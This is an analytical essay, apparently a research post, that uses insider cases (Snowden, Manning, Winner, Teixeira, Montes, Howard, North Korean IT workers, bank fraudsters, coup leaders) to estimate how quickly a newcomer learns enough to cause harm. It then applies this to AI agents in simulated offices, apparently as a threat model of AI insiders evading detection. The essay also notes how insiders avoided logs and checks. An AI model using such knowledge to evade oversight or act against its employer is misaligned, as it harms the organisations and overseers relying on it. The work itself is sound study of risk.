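The figure of 1.5 million documents is disputed. The House Intelligence Committee stated it as fact in September, but called it an estimate in its December press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). Gellman points out that the intelligence chiefs were guessing. Michael Flynn, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said they assumed Snowden took everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. The true figure could be far lower and still be much more than anyone could have read.

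The argument about motive is partly about when the motive arose. The committee presents Snowden as a disgruntled employee and stresses that the downloading began soon after the rebuke, two weeks later by its account but almost three by its own dates. Yet it also reports that a colleague from his previous NSA posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. Snowden replied on Twitter that the committee had shown no harmful intent, only years of complaints to his superiors (Common Dreams, *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden*, 2016). The committee found that none of those complaints questioned whether surveillance was legal or moral.

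There are at least three candidates for the date of his decision.

- **March 2013.** Snowden has said that his breaking point was testimony to Congress that month by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. This may have settled his mind about publishing. It can't explain the email to Greenwald three months earlier, let alone copying in July.
- **21 June 2012.** In the memoir he recalls walking into work on his 29th birthday and sensing that his life was narrowing towards "a single, still-indistinct act". By the committee's dates he sent his angry reply about the servers that same day.
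- **Before Hawaii.** emptywheel draws attention to an earlier passage, in which Snowden, recovering at home in Maryland, sets up a computer to help Iranians get round censorship. She thinks he was already looking for a way to act when he sought the Hawaii job. A review of the memoir in The Intercept (2019) traces the root of the decision back further still, to his first contact with the NSA.

If he had decided before the move, then M was zero for the Hawaii post, and he spent the 15 weeks only learning and waiting. If the wish came on his birthday, M was about 12 weeks, and he may have known enough for some time before he wanted to use it. By the committee's date for the copying, L is at most 15 weeks in both cases, but the dispute affects how far below 15 weeks L probably was.

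Snowden's intent is clearer in his next post, because he has said that he left Dell for Booz Allen specifically to reach more documents. He started on 30 March 2013, and emails in emptywheel's *How Did Booz Employee Analyst-Trainee Edward Snowden Get the Verizon 215 Order?* (2016) show that he was still training as an analyst around 5 to 12 April. He flew to Hong Kong on 19 May, a little over seven weeks after starting, having spent perhaps a month at the new desk. In that time he copied many files that the new job gave him access to. To get them out, however, he had to return after hours to his old workplace, where his new duties gave him no reason to be. He also relied on arrangements he had made during the previous year, even though this was the shortest stage of the case.

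## Insiders who acted soon after starting, or joined in order to act

Ames and Snowden had both worked in intelligence for years before they did any harm, so insiders who acted earlier in their careers give a tighter upper limit on L, the time needed to learn enough for the act. Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner and Jack Teixeira leaked secrets within months of reaching the post that gave them access, and Edward Lee Howard betrayed operations he had learned about as a trainee. Ana Montes and the North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false names give an even tighter limit, because they meant to misuse the job before they had it.

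### Howard: briefed for a job he never did

Howard joined the CIA in January 1981 and trained for two years for an assignment in Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Agent Gets Refuge in Moscow*. He was to pose as a budget officer at the US embassy. Sniffen (1986) reported for the Associated Press, in *CIA Defector Said to Seriously Damage U.S. Intelligence*, that the CIA fired him in June 1983 after a polygraph test, before he could start the assignment. State Department records still listed the Moscow embassy as his last post, presumably because it was his cover, according to a press cutting filed with *Letter to DDCI from George V. Lauder*.

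His access came from his training. The House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI Report* (1987) criticised the CIA for giving him details of several of its most sensitive operations while he was still on probation. According to the Los Angeles Times, he passed information to the KGB in Austria in the autumn of 1984, about three years and nine months after he was hired. But he had been out of the CIA for more than a year by then. He had learned everything he knew from the agency within 29 months, and the most important part came from briefings for a job he never did. He needed to remember what the CIA had told him and to realise that the KGB would want it, which an officer trained for Moscow would almost certainly have done.

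One of the sources Howard gave away, the engineer A. G. Tolkachev, was reportedly executed. American officials had thought of Howard as a troubled man with a failed career until a Soviet intelligence officer, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected in 1985 and identified him. David Wise, who wrote a book about the case, reported that another former CIA officer had already known of the betrayal. The Congressional Record's *Edward Lee Howard* (1991) reprints Wise's article. The FBI charged Howard on 23 September 1985, but he had already slipped away from its surveillance team, and he went on to Moscow. He never stood trial, and he maintained his innocence to interviewers, according to the Deseret News' *CIA defector dies in Moscow*. The date of the Austrian meeting is therefore less certain than the dates of his employment.

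### Manning, Winner and Teixeira: three to five months

Manning, then known as Bradley, was an army intelligence analyst. She told the court-martial that she entered active duty on 2 October 2007. She reached Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq on 11 October 2009, according to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw). Her work gave her access to military incident reports, assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and diplomatic cables. She downloaded and indexed the incident reports as part of her job, and they were the first thing she leaked in bulk.

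The appeals court says Chelsea Manning uploaded the incident reports to WikiLeaks in January 2010, while on leave in Maryland. The U.S. Army's (2011) charge sheet alleges that she had unauthorised possession of one set of classified records at some point between 31 December 2009 and 9 February 2010. Her covering note said the incident reports ran to the last minute of 31 December, so she can't have finished copying them before then. She therefore first leaked material about 12 to 17 weeks after arriving in Iraq.

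Manning had outside guidance on what to take. WikiLeaks advertised for particular kinds of material, and she searched government databases for them. In March she asked its leader, Julian Assange, whether the Guantánamo assessments would be valuable, and sent about 700 of them after he said yes. She did need to know how people behaved at the base. By her own account everyone carried discs of music and films in and out, so hers attracted no attention. Nobody at the base seems to have noticed her problems copying the diplomatic cables either. She downloaded about 250,000 of them, but one large file was corrupt and she couldn't upload everything.

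Manning was caught because she told Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had met online, what she had done. She began telling him on 20 May 2010, he reported her five days later, and the Army had her in confinement by about 30 May.

Reality Winner took even less time, counting from her hiring. She had spent six years in the Air Force, where she worked as a linguist, before a contractor placed her at an NSA site in Georgia. According to the FBI's affidavit of June 2017, she started on or about 13 February and printed a top-secret report about Russian hacking and the 2016 election on or about 9 May, 12 weeks later. She then mailed it to The Intercept. She was cleared to open the report, although her work didn't require it. The report was only a few days old when she printed it, so she could hardly have leaked it sooner. To leak it, she needed to be able to find it, print it and carry it out.

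She knew much less about how the NSA would trace a leak. The Intercept showed officials a copy of the report to check that it was genuine, and creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed it and carried it out by hand. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report. Of those six, only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, 25 days after she printed it.

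Teixeira looked after computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He enlisted on 26 September 2019, got his top-secret clearance on 29 June 2021 and began a tour of federal duty at the unit on 1 October, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). The FBI assessed at the time that he had started posting secrets on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. The Justice Department's *Air National Guardsman Pleads Guilty to Unlawfully Disclosing Classified National Defense Information* later put the start at around January 2022. Either date would mean he began three to five months into the tour.

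He maintained a top-secret network, and the access he needed for this also let him read the intelligence on it. The unit encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. On quiet night shifts he worked in a crew of three who mainly minded the air conditioning and answered the phones, and nobody controlled what they printed. He would have learned most of what he needed to know in a few such shifts.

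Yet between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, colleagues caught him four times showing too much interest in intelligence, and one of those times he was copying something onto a sticky note. Superiors twice told him to stop. Three people who knew they should report the details to security officials chose not to, partly because they feared security would "overreact". The Air Force Inspector General thinks proper reporting might have shortened the leak by several months. Reporting could not have prevented the leak, because colleagues first caught him about half a year after he started posting.

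Jack Teixeira was exposed by someone outside his unit, a teenager in his chat group who began reposting his photographs of documents elsewhere on 28 February 2023, according to The Day's *Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to leaking intelligence documents on Discord* (2024). The FBI arrested him on 13 April. By then he had disclosed hundreds of pages, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison for this, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

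### Montes: recruited before she had the job

Ana Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department when she agreed, over dinner in New York in December 1984, to help Nicaragua's left-wing government by working with Cuban intelligence. Her job gave her access to mostly old secrets, one case at a time, so in June 1985 she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She started there as an analyst in September. Most public information about her career comes from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which drew on more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings and an interview with her.

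Montes has always denied that Cuba told her to apply to the DIA, but her lawyer said during plea negotiations that the Cubans had picked out the agency and helped with her application. By either account she joined intending to spy, since she admits that she wanted the job for its access.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's review gives no date for the first secret she passed from the DIA. She probably passed it within four months of starting there, because she was meeting handlers in Washington every two or three weeks from about January 1986 and had travelled to New York to meet them before that. She may not have had much to tell them at first, since she spent much of her first year in training or waiting for full approval. The review gives two dates for her first access to the most sensitive class of intelligence: September 1985, under a temporary waiver, and 5 February 1986,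 after a formal briefing.

Montes knew very little about the armed forces when she arrived. "I did not know the difference between a corporal and a colonel," she said later. She also made a newcomer's mistake by being too open about her politics. An official raised doubts about her loyalty because of her views on Nicaragua, and an investigator questioned her about this during her background check in 1986. The DIA's security staff consulted its lawyers that July and dropped the matter. Montes concluded that she had to be more careful about what she said.

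She didn't know what the DIA monitored, so she assumed that it monitored everything. She never took papers out of the building. She memorised what she wanted to pass on, and she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work. She probably passed on a good deal less material as a result, but she could begin before she knew where the real checks were. Caution can apparently replace some situated knowledge, at least for a spy who is willing to work slowly.

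She took much longer to gain influence. She began working on Nicaragua full-time in 1990 and on Cuba in February 1993, nearly seven and a half years after joining. By then managers gave her the difficult jobs, and she represented the DIA in meetings with other agencies and briefed senior officials. When Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to the exile group Brothers to the Rescue in February 1996, she spent about two weeks at the Pentagon as an expert for the Joint Chiefs' task force. A colleague reported his suspicion that she had helped Cuba shape American opinion about the incident, but the DIA's investigator could not substantiate it. There is strong evidence that she was in a position to influence American policy, but the published evidence that she did so is much weaker.

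American investigators knew from about 1998 that Cuba had an agent somewhere in US intelligence, but at first they thought the agent was most likely in the CIA. The FBI had not yet reached the Defense Department on its list when the search turned to Montes, more or less by chance. One counterintelligence official said they caught her only because they "got lucky". The FBI would have preferred to watch her for longer, but it arrested her on 21 September 2001 because the DIA was about to involve her in work on the war in Afghanistan.

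### North Korean IT workers

Since 2024 the US Justice Department has brought a series of cases about North Koreans who get remote IT jobs using stolen or borrowed identities. In the best-known one, Christina Chapman of Arizona kept company laptops running in her home so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

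These workers all joined with a purpose, usually to earn a salary for the North Korean government. In 2022 the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned employers that such workers normally do ordinary IT work, but that some had used their access to help North Korean hackers. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many did only the job. It was probably most of them, because the cases involve hundreds of employers and describe theft or extortion at relatively few, though some thefts will have gone unnoticed. Workers also had a reason not to steal, since it could get them dismissed and end their salary. According to a December 2024 indictment in Missouri, managers ordered workers to earn at least $10,000 a month.

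Those who did steal did so at very different points after being hired. An indictment in Georgia in June 2025 alleges that two men stole from the virtual currency companies they worked for. One, hired around May 2021, took about $175,000 in February 2022, about nine months later. The other, hired around December 2020, took about $740,000 in March 2022, about 15 months later. According to the indictment, both acted once their employers trusted them with projects that gave access to the money.

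In July 2024, the security firm KnowBe4 sent a laptop to a new software engineer, who began loading malicious software onto it as soon as it arrived. The firm's monitoring detected this, and staff cut the machine off within about half an hour. Lee and titotal expect visible early failures of this kind. In other cases the harm came at the end of the job. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers, once discovered, were threatening to publish stolen code and data unless the companies paid.

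### The intervals side by side

| Insider | Hiring to first known harmful act | Start of the relevant post to that act | That act to arrest, charge or discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | about 3 years 9 months, of which 29 months in the CIA | never took up the post | about a year |
| Manning | 2 years 3 to 4 months | 12 to 17 weeks | 4 to 5 months |
| Winner | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 25 days |
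| Teixeira | 2 years 3 to 5 months | 3 to 5 months | 13 to 15 months |
| Montes (at the DIA) | probably 4 months or less | probably 4 months or less | more than 15 years |
| Two IT workers in the Georgia case | about 9 and 15 months | about 9 and 15 months | more than 3 years |
| IT worker at KnowBe4 | the day the laptop arrived | the day the laptop arrived | about half an hour |

For the IT workers, the table includes theft and sabotage but not the fraud of taking the job, which began on the first day.

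Manning, Winner, Teixeira and Snowden all leaked within about five months of starting the relevant post. Snowden took 15 weeks, according to the official account. These are some of the quickest cases on record, so five months is not the average. None of the four was new to secret work. Manning and Teixeira had each served in the military for about two years, and Winner for six. They may have learned a particular office in a few months, but they already knew how to handle classified systems.

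The two Georgia IT workers are closer to real newcomers. They could program but presumably knew almost nothing about their employers on the first day. They took 9 and 15 months to act, compared with 12 weeks, but they spent some of that time waiting for assignments that would give them access to the money.

Manning and Winner, like Snowden, could leave much of the work to the people who received their files. But sustained influence depends on colleagues taking the insider's word, and they need time to see that her work is good. Montes's seven and a half years therefore included her own learning, the time the DIA needed to learn to trust her, and the time it took for the Cuba job to come up.

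### Were they fast because they were careless?

One objection is that the public cases make harmful insiders look quicker than they are, because reckless people act early and get caught while patient ones wait and stay out of the records. This is a good reason not to treat 12 weeks as typical, but a weaker reason to doubt the limit on L, because a careless leak that reaches its destination still shows that the person knew enough to leak.

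An insider needs more knowledge to get away with a leak than to make one. Winner's case best supports the objection. After 12 weeks she knew enough to get the report to The Intercept, which published it, but not enough to avoid arrest within the month. KnowBe4's engineer achieved nothing. Teixeira was also careless, and his colleagues noticed, but he kept posting for more than a year.

Manning fits this pattern less well. She was careless in confiding in Lamo, a stranger, but longer experience of the Army would not obviously have taught her to distrust him, and her handling of the files at the base had gone undetected for months. Howard had already left, and it took a defector to expose him. Montes is the clearest exception, since she began within months and was careful enough to avoid arrest for more than 15 years.

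Failed attempts do appear in the records, at least when they are prosecuted. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, examined 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990. Three-quarters passed information, and the authorities intercepted the rest, about 17 people, before they could. Some of those 17 may have failed for reasons that had little to do with their workplaces. The volunteers in the group most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, and someone who knows their office well may not know who is watching the embassy.

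## What collections of insider cases show about timing

Cases such as Winner's show how quickly an insider can act, but they drew attention partly because they were unusual. Several American research groups have gathered dozens or hundreds of cases and recorded the same details about each. One of them, CERT, studied fraud in the financial sector and found that an average of more than five years passed between hiring and the fraud, far longer than the 12 weeks Winner took to act.

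### Five years to the first fraud

Cummings and colleagues took 67 insider frauds from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and added 13 frauds by outsiders for comparison. Courts had convicted all but one of the insiders. In the 47 cases where the researchers knew the key dates, almost 32 months passed on average between the first known fraud and its detection, and nearly five more before the employer went to the police.

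The study gives no median for the time from hiring to fraud, and an average can be well above the typical case. If nine clerks start stealing after two years and a tenth starts after thirty, the average is 4.8 years. Other figures in the study are lopsided this way. Frauds involving personal data, such as customers' account details, lasted 19 months on average, but the median was six months. So the typical fraudster may well have started before the fifth year.

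The study's figures for length of service don't clearly show how long insiders had worked for their employer before their first act. Insiders who stole personal data had served 7.5 years on average and the other fraudsters 11.2 years, but both figures run to the day they were fired. Subtracting the average length of each kind of fraud, 19 and 27 months, puts the first act at roughly six and nine years. Both estimates are higher than the overall average of just over five years, presumably because the averages come from different sets of cases. Data thieves may still tend to start sooner after being hired. They were younger when they began, 32 on average compared with 40, and fewer of them were managers. A call-centre worker can also copy a customer's record during an ordinary shift.

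The choice of cases probably pushed the average up. Cummings and colleagues wanted frauds that involved information technology, so they left out quite a few bank tellers who had pocketed cash from their drawers. A new employee could commit that kind of theft sooner than almost any other kind.

*Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) updated the study using CERT's files, which had grown to cover more than 1,600 insider incidents of all kinds. The average time from hiring to fraud was still about five years, but the average time to detection had risen to 42 months.

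### Why five years is not a learning time

Most of the frauds required no skill that takes five years to learn. In 57 of the 80 cases, the fraudsters used access that came with their work or got round a procedure by simple, non-technical means. Many sent fraudulent wire transfers through the same system that everyone else used for real ones. Only six of the 80 had technical jobs. Three of those six worked on help desks, and four needed no technical method.

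The insiders probably spent much of the five years with no wish to steal. Cummings and colleagues saw money troubles and personal crises behind individual frauds, but no common event, such as a divorce or a bankruptcy, that regularly came just before them. If every employee had the same small chance of turning to fraud in each month of service, the average service of people starting a fraud would match that of the whole staff. A bank whose employees had been there for five years on average would then produce a five-year figure even if they could learn how to commit the fraud in a day.

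Some of the time was spent gaining trust. About half of the insiders were managers, and many of these had served loyally for a long time before the fraud. Cummings and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process in which long service brings trust, trust brings promotion and wider access, and the employer then relaxes its checks. During the five years, managers also learned where the controls were weak, but they still needed their colleagues to stop checking. Junior staff had less need to wait because the trust they abused came with their duties. Not all senior fraudsters waited either. A vice-president of a credit union began charging personal expenses to his company card soon after he was hired, and covered some of them with fake invoices.

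Better evidence on motive comes from the defence world. PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre set up after a spy scandal in the 1980s, has collected cases of espionage and leaking for decades. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people who removed defence material, most of it classified, without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case using public sources.

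Only nine of the 83 had sought out a particular job to take material. These nine may include people who turned after joining, because the researchers also counted refusing a promotion to keep one's access. They found no sign of such a plan for the other 74, although public sources could easily omit one. Twenty people had suffered a setback at work that helped them decide, such as a demotion, a lost clearance or a refused request for leave. Trouble in a marriage or relationship contributed to the decision for eight people, and a personal loss, such as a death or a bankruptcy, for four. M was therefore well above zero for most of these people, and their time in the job before the first act is weak evidence about L.

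The nine would be the most useful group for estimating L, but Jaros and colleagues did not report how long anyone in the study had been in the job before first taking something. They measured the time from the first act to the arrest. Of the 79 people for whom they could work this out, 32 were arrested within two years and 11 after more than ten.

They also compared what people took with what they had clearance to see. None of the 23 people for whom both were public had taken anything classified above their own clearance. That fits the idea that insiders mostly take what their job already gives them access to, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a clearance covers far more than a person's own work. Winner's clearance covered the report she leaked, for example, although she had no need to read it. Snowden used access borrowed from colleagues, but he isn't among the 83 because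 he has never stood trial.

Getting the material out was rarely complicated either. Among the 45 people whose methods were public, the most common method was to carry it out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag. Ten memorised it, as Montes did.

### Cases that nobody counts

All these collections consist of people who were caught, and in most cases convicted. An invented example shows how this affects timing. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, 2,000 of them in their first year. Over one year, 100 people try to steal: 50 newcomers, who have been there for six months on average, and 50 longer-serving employees, who have been there for eight years.

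| What happens | Newcomers | Old hands |
|---|---|---|
| They fail at once and leave quietly | 30 | 5 |
| They succeed for a while, and a court later convicts them | 10 | 30 |
| They succeed, and nobody finds out | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

A researcher who collects the 40 convictions will find an average of 6.1 years from hiring to theft, but the average for all 100 people who tried to steal is 4.25 years. The researcher's files leave out the 30 newcomers, out of 50, who failed at their first attempt. Three-quarters of the known thieves are longer-serving staff, yet newcomers at this bank were four times as likely to try, with 2.5 per cent of them doing so (50 out of 2,000) compared with about 0.6 per cent of longer-serving staff (50 out of 8,000).

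The average can also be too low. If the long-serving employees hid their thefts so well that courts convicted only five of them, the researcher would have 15 cases with an average of three years. Without knowing who escapes conviction, we can't tell whether the average in a real collection is too high or too low.

Cases like the one in the first row of the table certainly happen. Cummings and colleagues note that many employers never go to court, because insider cases are hard to prove, the sentences are mild and the publicity is bad. An employer who stops a clerk on the first attempt has lost nothing, and so has even less reason to call the police. Lee and titotal expect failures like this, and a collection of convictions would miss most of them.

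Official policy also affects how many spies are counted. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, describe how the US government shifted in the 1970s from quietly neutralising spies to prosecuting them. Laws passed in 1978 and 1980 then made it easier to watch suspects and to protect secrets in court. Partly for these reasons, the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s, though other cases remain classified.

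None of the collections includes a comparison group of harmless employees, but clearance figures give a rough idea of how large that group is. The Defense Department had 4.3 million security clearances in force in 1985, and the authorities arrested 62 Americans for espionage-related crimes during the whole decade. That is about one arrest for every 70,000 clearances, and some of those arrested didn't have a clearance. Cummings and colleagues similarly warn against using their findings as a profile, because the description of their fraudsters probably fits many honest people in the same industry.

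No large collection of insider cases from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how long insiders had served before their first offence. The largest, *Report to the Nations* (2026), covers 2,402 frauds from a survey that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) ran in the summer of 2025. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, which favours cases involving people senior enough to steal a lot. *When employee loyalty becomes a blind spot for fraud* (Gibson, 2026) highlights the survey's median loss of $200,000 in cases where the employee had served for more than ten years. That figure measures how much long-serving employees take, not how soon employees start stealing.

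Some people lie their way into a job, as the North Korean IT workers do. Most fraudulent hires get company log-ins before anyone detects them, according to Coker (2026), in *Most Fraudulent Hires Receive Credentials Before Detection*. So hiring checks often fail to keep such people out, but having a log-in doesn't mean they have done harm or know how to.

### Spies who failed at the first attempt

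Espionage is a partial exception to the problem of missing failures, because trying to sell secrets is a crime even if nobody receives them. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 150 American spies, of whom the authorities intercepted 39 (26 per cent) before they could pass anything. Herbig later extended the list to 209, with 54 interceptions (also 26 per cent).

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
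|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 at the first act | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 to 29 | 34% | 46% | 16% |
| 30 to 39 | 38% | 20% | 33% |
| 40 or over | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

In the earlier count, the people whom the authorities intercepted before they passed anything had a median age of 24, compared with 34 for those who passed something. Those intercepted also had less education, and 70 per cent were in the armed forces, nearly all in the lower or middle enlisted ranks. Three-quarters of these failed attempts date from the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets.

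These young men mostly lacked knowledge of the world outside their workplace, such as who was watching the Soviet embassy, so their failures are weaker evidence than they first seem that people who know little will fail where others can see. Michael Tobias, a sailor, stole cards used for coding messages without trouble, but then telephoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell them back, apparently because its name suggested that it dealt in secrets. It isn't clear that another five years on his ship would have taught him whom to call.

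Other details in the earlier count support this. All but one of the spies recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information. Such a service tells its recruits how to deliver the material, so they don't have to find a buyer. Of the 26 Army spies, 24 passed something, but only eight of the 25 Navy spies did. A better understanding of their workplaces is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Where the spies made the attempt may explain part of it, since 87 per cent of the intercepted spies began in the United States, where the FBI could watch for them, compared with 59 per cent of the others.

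Age is a poor stand-in for time in the job, since a man of 45 may have started last month. It does limit how long the very young can have served. Ten of the 209 spies began before they turned 20, and any of those who were in the armed forces, which take nobody under 17, had served for less than three years. The older spies of recent decades don't show that espionage has become harder to learn, because the mix of people changed, with twice the share of contractors as in the earlier periods. Herbig also counted more offences outside classic spying, such as breaking export controls. By her count, 29 of the 67 people in the latest group held no security clearance when they began, and 11 of those 29 passed on unclassified information.

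Part of the fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, must come from how the cases are counted. Someone who began in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and spies who have stayed hidden aren't in the table. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes for Cuba, began in 1983, but the public learned of her only in 2013, so a count made in 2005 would have left her out. The most recent column may look quite different in twenty years if more cases come to light.

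### Which acts take the most knowledge

The collections also contain enough detail to put harmful acts in a rough order by how much an insider has to know.

Destruction is near the bottom. Miller describes a systems administrator at a financial firm who was angry that bonuses would be half the usual size. He planted a hidden program that later struck about 2,000 servers at head office and 370 in the branches, and cost the firm more than $3 million. His job running the network had taught him all he needed to do this. He had also bet that the firm's share price would fall, but it didn't, so this is another case of an insider who understood his workplace but misjudged the world outside it.

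Copying information takes little more, especially when somebody else decides which information to take. Over three months, a criminal gave one of the bank managers in the CERT study the names of 25 account holders, and the manager passed back their details. The criminal made false identity papers and sent people to withdraw a total of $228,000. The manager only had to look up the customers, but he apparently didn't consider that the bank logged who opened their records. Investigators used the logs to find him.

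Stealing money more than once requires some sense of what people will overlook. Cummings and colleagues give the example of a temporary employee who processed large cash deposits. Over three months, the employee stole more than $92,000 by making fake deposit bags with the bank's own equipment, leaving them in the vault and taking the real ones. All 12 affected customers complained that a deposit was missing, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. Among the study's examples, a temp is about the closest to a newcomer.

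An insider who steals for years has to know when audits happen and what they cover, and has to keep hiding the thefts. Among junior staff in the CERT study, frauds by accountants lasted 41 months on average, compared with ten for customer service workers. Accountants were often the people who would have checked for such a fraud. Even for them, hiding it can take constant work. Miller describes a manager at a small bank who for five years covered the shortfall in one customer's account with money from another's. The scheme collapsed when the manager went into hospital and could no longer make the transfers.

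Influence over colleagues can make this work easier, but it takes longer to acquire. Another manager in Miller's examples persuaded superiors to keep an old computer system instead of adopting a new one with better controls. The manager then issued nearly 250 fraudulent cheques, worth close to $50 million, over almost 20 years, with the help of at least nine unwitting colleagues. A new employee could have understood the old system's weakness fairly soon, but management seems much less likely to have taken a new employee's advice about replacing it.

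Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised trading at the French bank Société Générale required more specialised knowledge. Kerviel joined in 2000 and spent about five years in jobs supporting and checking the traders. In 2005 he became a junior trader and began making the unauthorised bets. By January 2008 they had grown to about €50 billion, hidden behind fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out, and the bank lost €4.9 billion closing them. His hire-to-act interval was about five years and his post-to-act interval less than one. Unlike most of the CERT fraudsters, he probably needed much of the earlier period, because he had learned then how the bank's checks worked and what answers would satisfy the people who ran them. They queried his trades dozens of times and accepted his explanations.

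An insider can get past such checks without spending five years in a back office. A currency trader in Miller's examples, who was losing money and feared for his job, did so by talking colleagues out of tracking and confirming his trades. A court later ordered him to repay $700 million.

Taking over a whole institution is at the top of the order because it requires obedience from many people who could refuse. Military coups are the best-documented attempts. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compared more than 400 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 by the rank of their leaders. Attempts by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, those by middle-ranking officers about two-fifths, and those by junior officers and ordinary soldiers a little over a quarter.

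Generals have served for decades, so these figures could mean that long experience of an army helps people seize it. Singh emphasises position more. Soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another, so a coup succeeds when its leaders convince the rest of the army that it already has. A general can do this by calling a meeting of other commanders, while a sergeant has to capture the radio station and bluff. Rank brings both knowledge and authority, so the success rates alone can't separate their effects.

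Coup figures have an advantage over collections of fraudsters and spies because a failed coup is hard to keep secret. Singh could therefore count the failures, at least among plots that led to an attempt. Failures were common at every rank and most common among plotters with the least authority, though even they succeeded in more than one attempt in four.

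## How fast new employees and AI agents learn an unfamiliar organisation

Insider cases give only an indirect measure of how fast people learn, because the insiders spent an unknown part of each interval on something else. Learning is easier to measure in honest employees, because they want to do the job from the first day and in some trades there is a record of everything they finish.

### How long people take

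Software development is one of these trades, because each change to a program is recorded with its author's name and a date. In 2010 Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus used project records to track how developers' output grew after they joined a project. The number of tasks a developer finished each month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months to do so in a large one.

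A plain count of completed tasks doesn't account for difficulty, so a developer who finishes ten small repairs in March and ten difficult ones in October looks no more productive in October. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty, output kept rising for the whole three years they measured. The tasks also became steadily more important to customers, to the team, to the system as a whole and to later work. *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* (Zhou and Mockus, 2014) summarised the earlier result as three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. The real figure may be higher, because output was still rising when the measurements ended.

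Developers in the smaller projects needed a few months, about as long as in the quickest insider cases, such as Manning's and Winner's. The comparison is loose, since printing a report is easier than repairing an unfamiliar program. Still, both kinds of evidence indicate that a few months in a post is often enough for ordinary competence.

The three years for central tasks look more like Montes's slow rise at the DIA, because newcomers spend some of that time waiting for others to give them important work. Project leaders presumably want to see a good deal of routine work first. A record of finished tasks doesn't show how long a developer spent learning and how long colleagues spent deciding whether to give them important work. Zhou and Mockus also warn that relationships of this kind vary between projects and often weaken as researchers collect more data.

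Office work in general leaves fewer records, so psychologists and management scholars mostly ask newcomers how they are adjusting. Talya Bauer and colleagues pooled this research in 2007. They judged adjustment by how well newcomers understood what the job required, how confident they felt about doing it, and whether their colleagues accepted them. A more recent review that updates theirs found 256 suitable studies and could use 183. Both reviews relate adjustment to later results such as performance and staying in the job. Neither shows how long newcomers take to learn, because a correlation between acceptance and performance would look the same whether acceptance took a month or a year.

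Bauer's three measures are still useful for comparing new employees with AI. Clarity about the job depends mostly on information, much of which an AI can get from documents. Newcomers can't gain their colleagues' acceptance by reading, and that acceptance is probably how they learn much of who trusts whom.

### AI agents in simulated firms

Researchers have built simulated companies to test how well AI agents do office work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) recreates the internal websites and data of a small software firm, with language models playing the other employees. The best agent completed 30 per cent of the tasks without help. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same firm to test agents that have many more tools.

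The 30 per cent figure is now two years old, and agents have improved a great deal since. WorkBench, another office test from 2024, gives an agent an inbox of 500 emails, a calendar, a customer list, a project board and website statistics. It sets 690 tasks, such as checking whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, booking a meeting about it. The best agent completed 43 per cent of the tasks in March 2024. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 98 per cent. Part of the rise may be due to memorisation, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024. Styles and Miller also corrected faults in the test, and these corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 49 to 57 per cent when they ran it on both versions.

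Styles and Miller's count of failures is more directly relevant to visible early failure. It separates tasks that an agent merely failed to finish from those in which it did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person. Harmful failures fell from 26 per cent of all tasks to 1.9 per cent. But Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks and did damage in about 13 of those, while fewer than half of GPT-4's failures in 2024 were harmful. These figures don't support Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. The best agent makes far fewer mistakes than before, but a colleague might well notice most of those that remain.

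WorkBench provides little evidence about how agents learn a workplace, because its tool descriptions now give them the office's rules in advance. Agents still occasionally overlook these rules. For example, most of the search tools return at most five results, a limit given in their descriptions, but an agent sometimes takes five calendar entries for the complete list.

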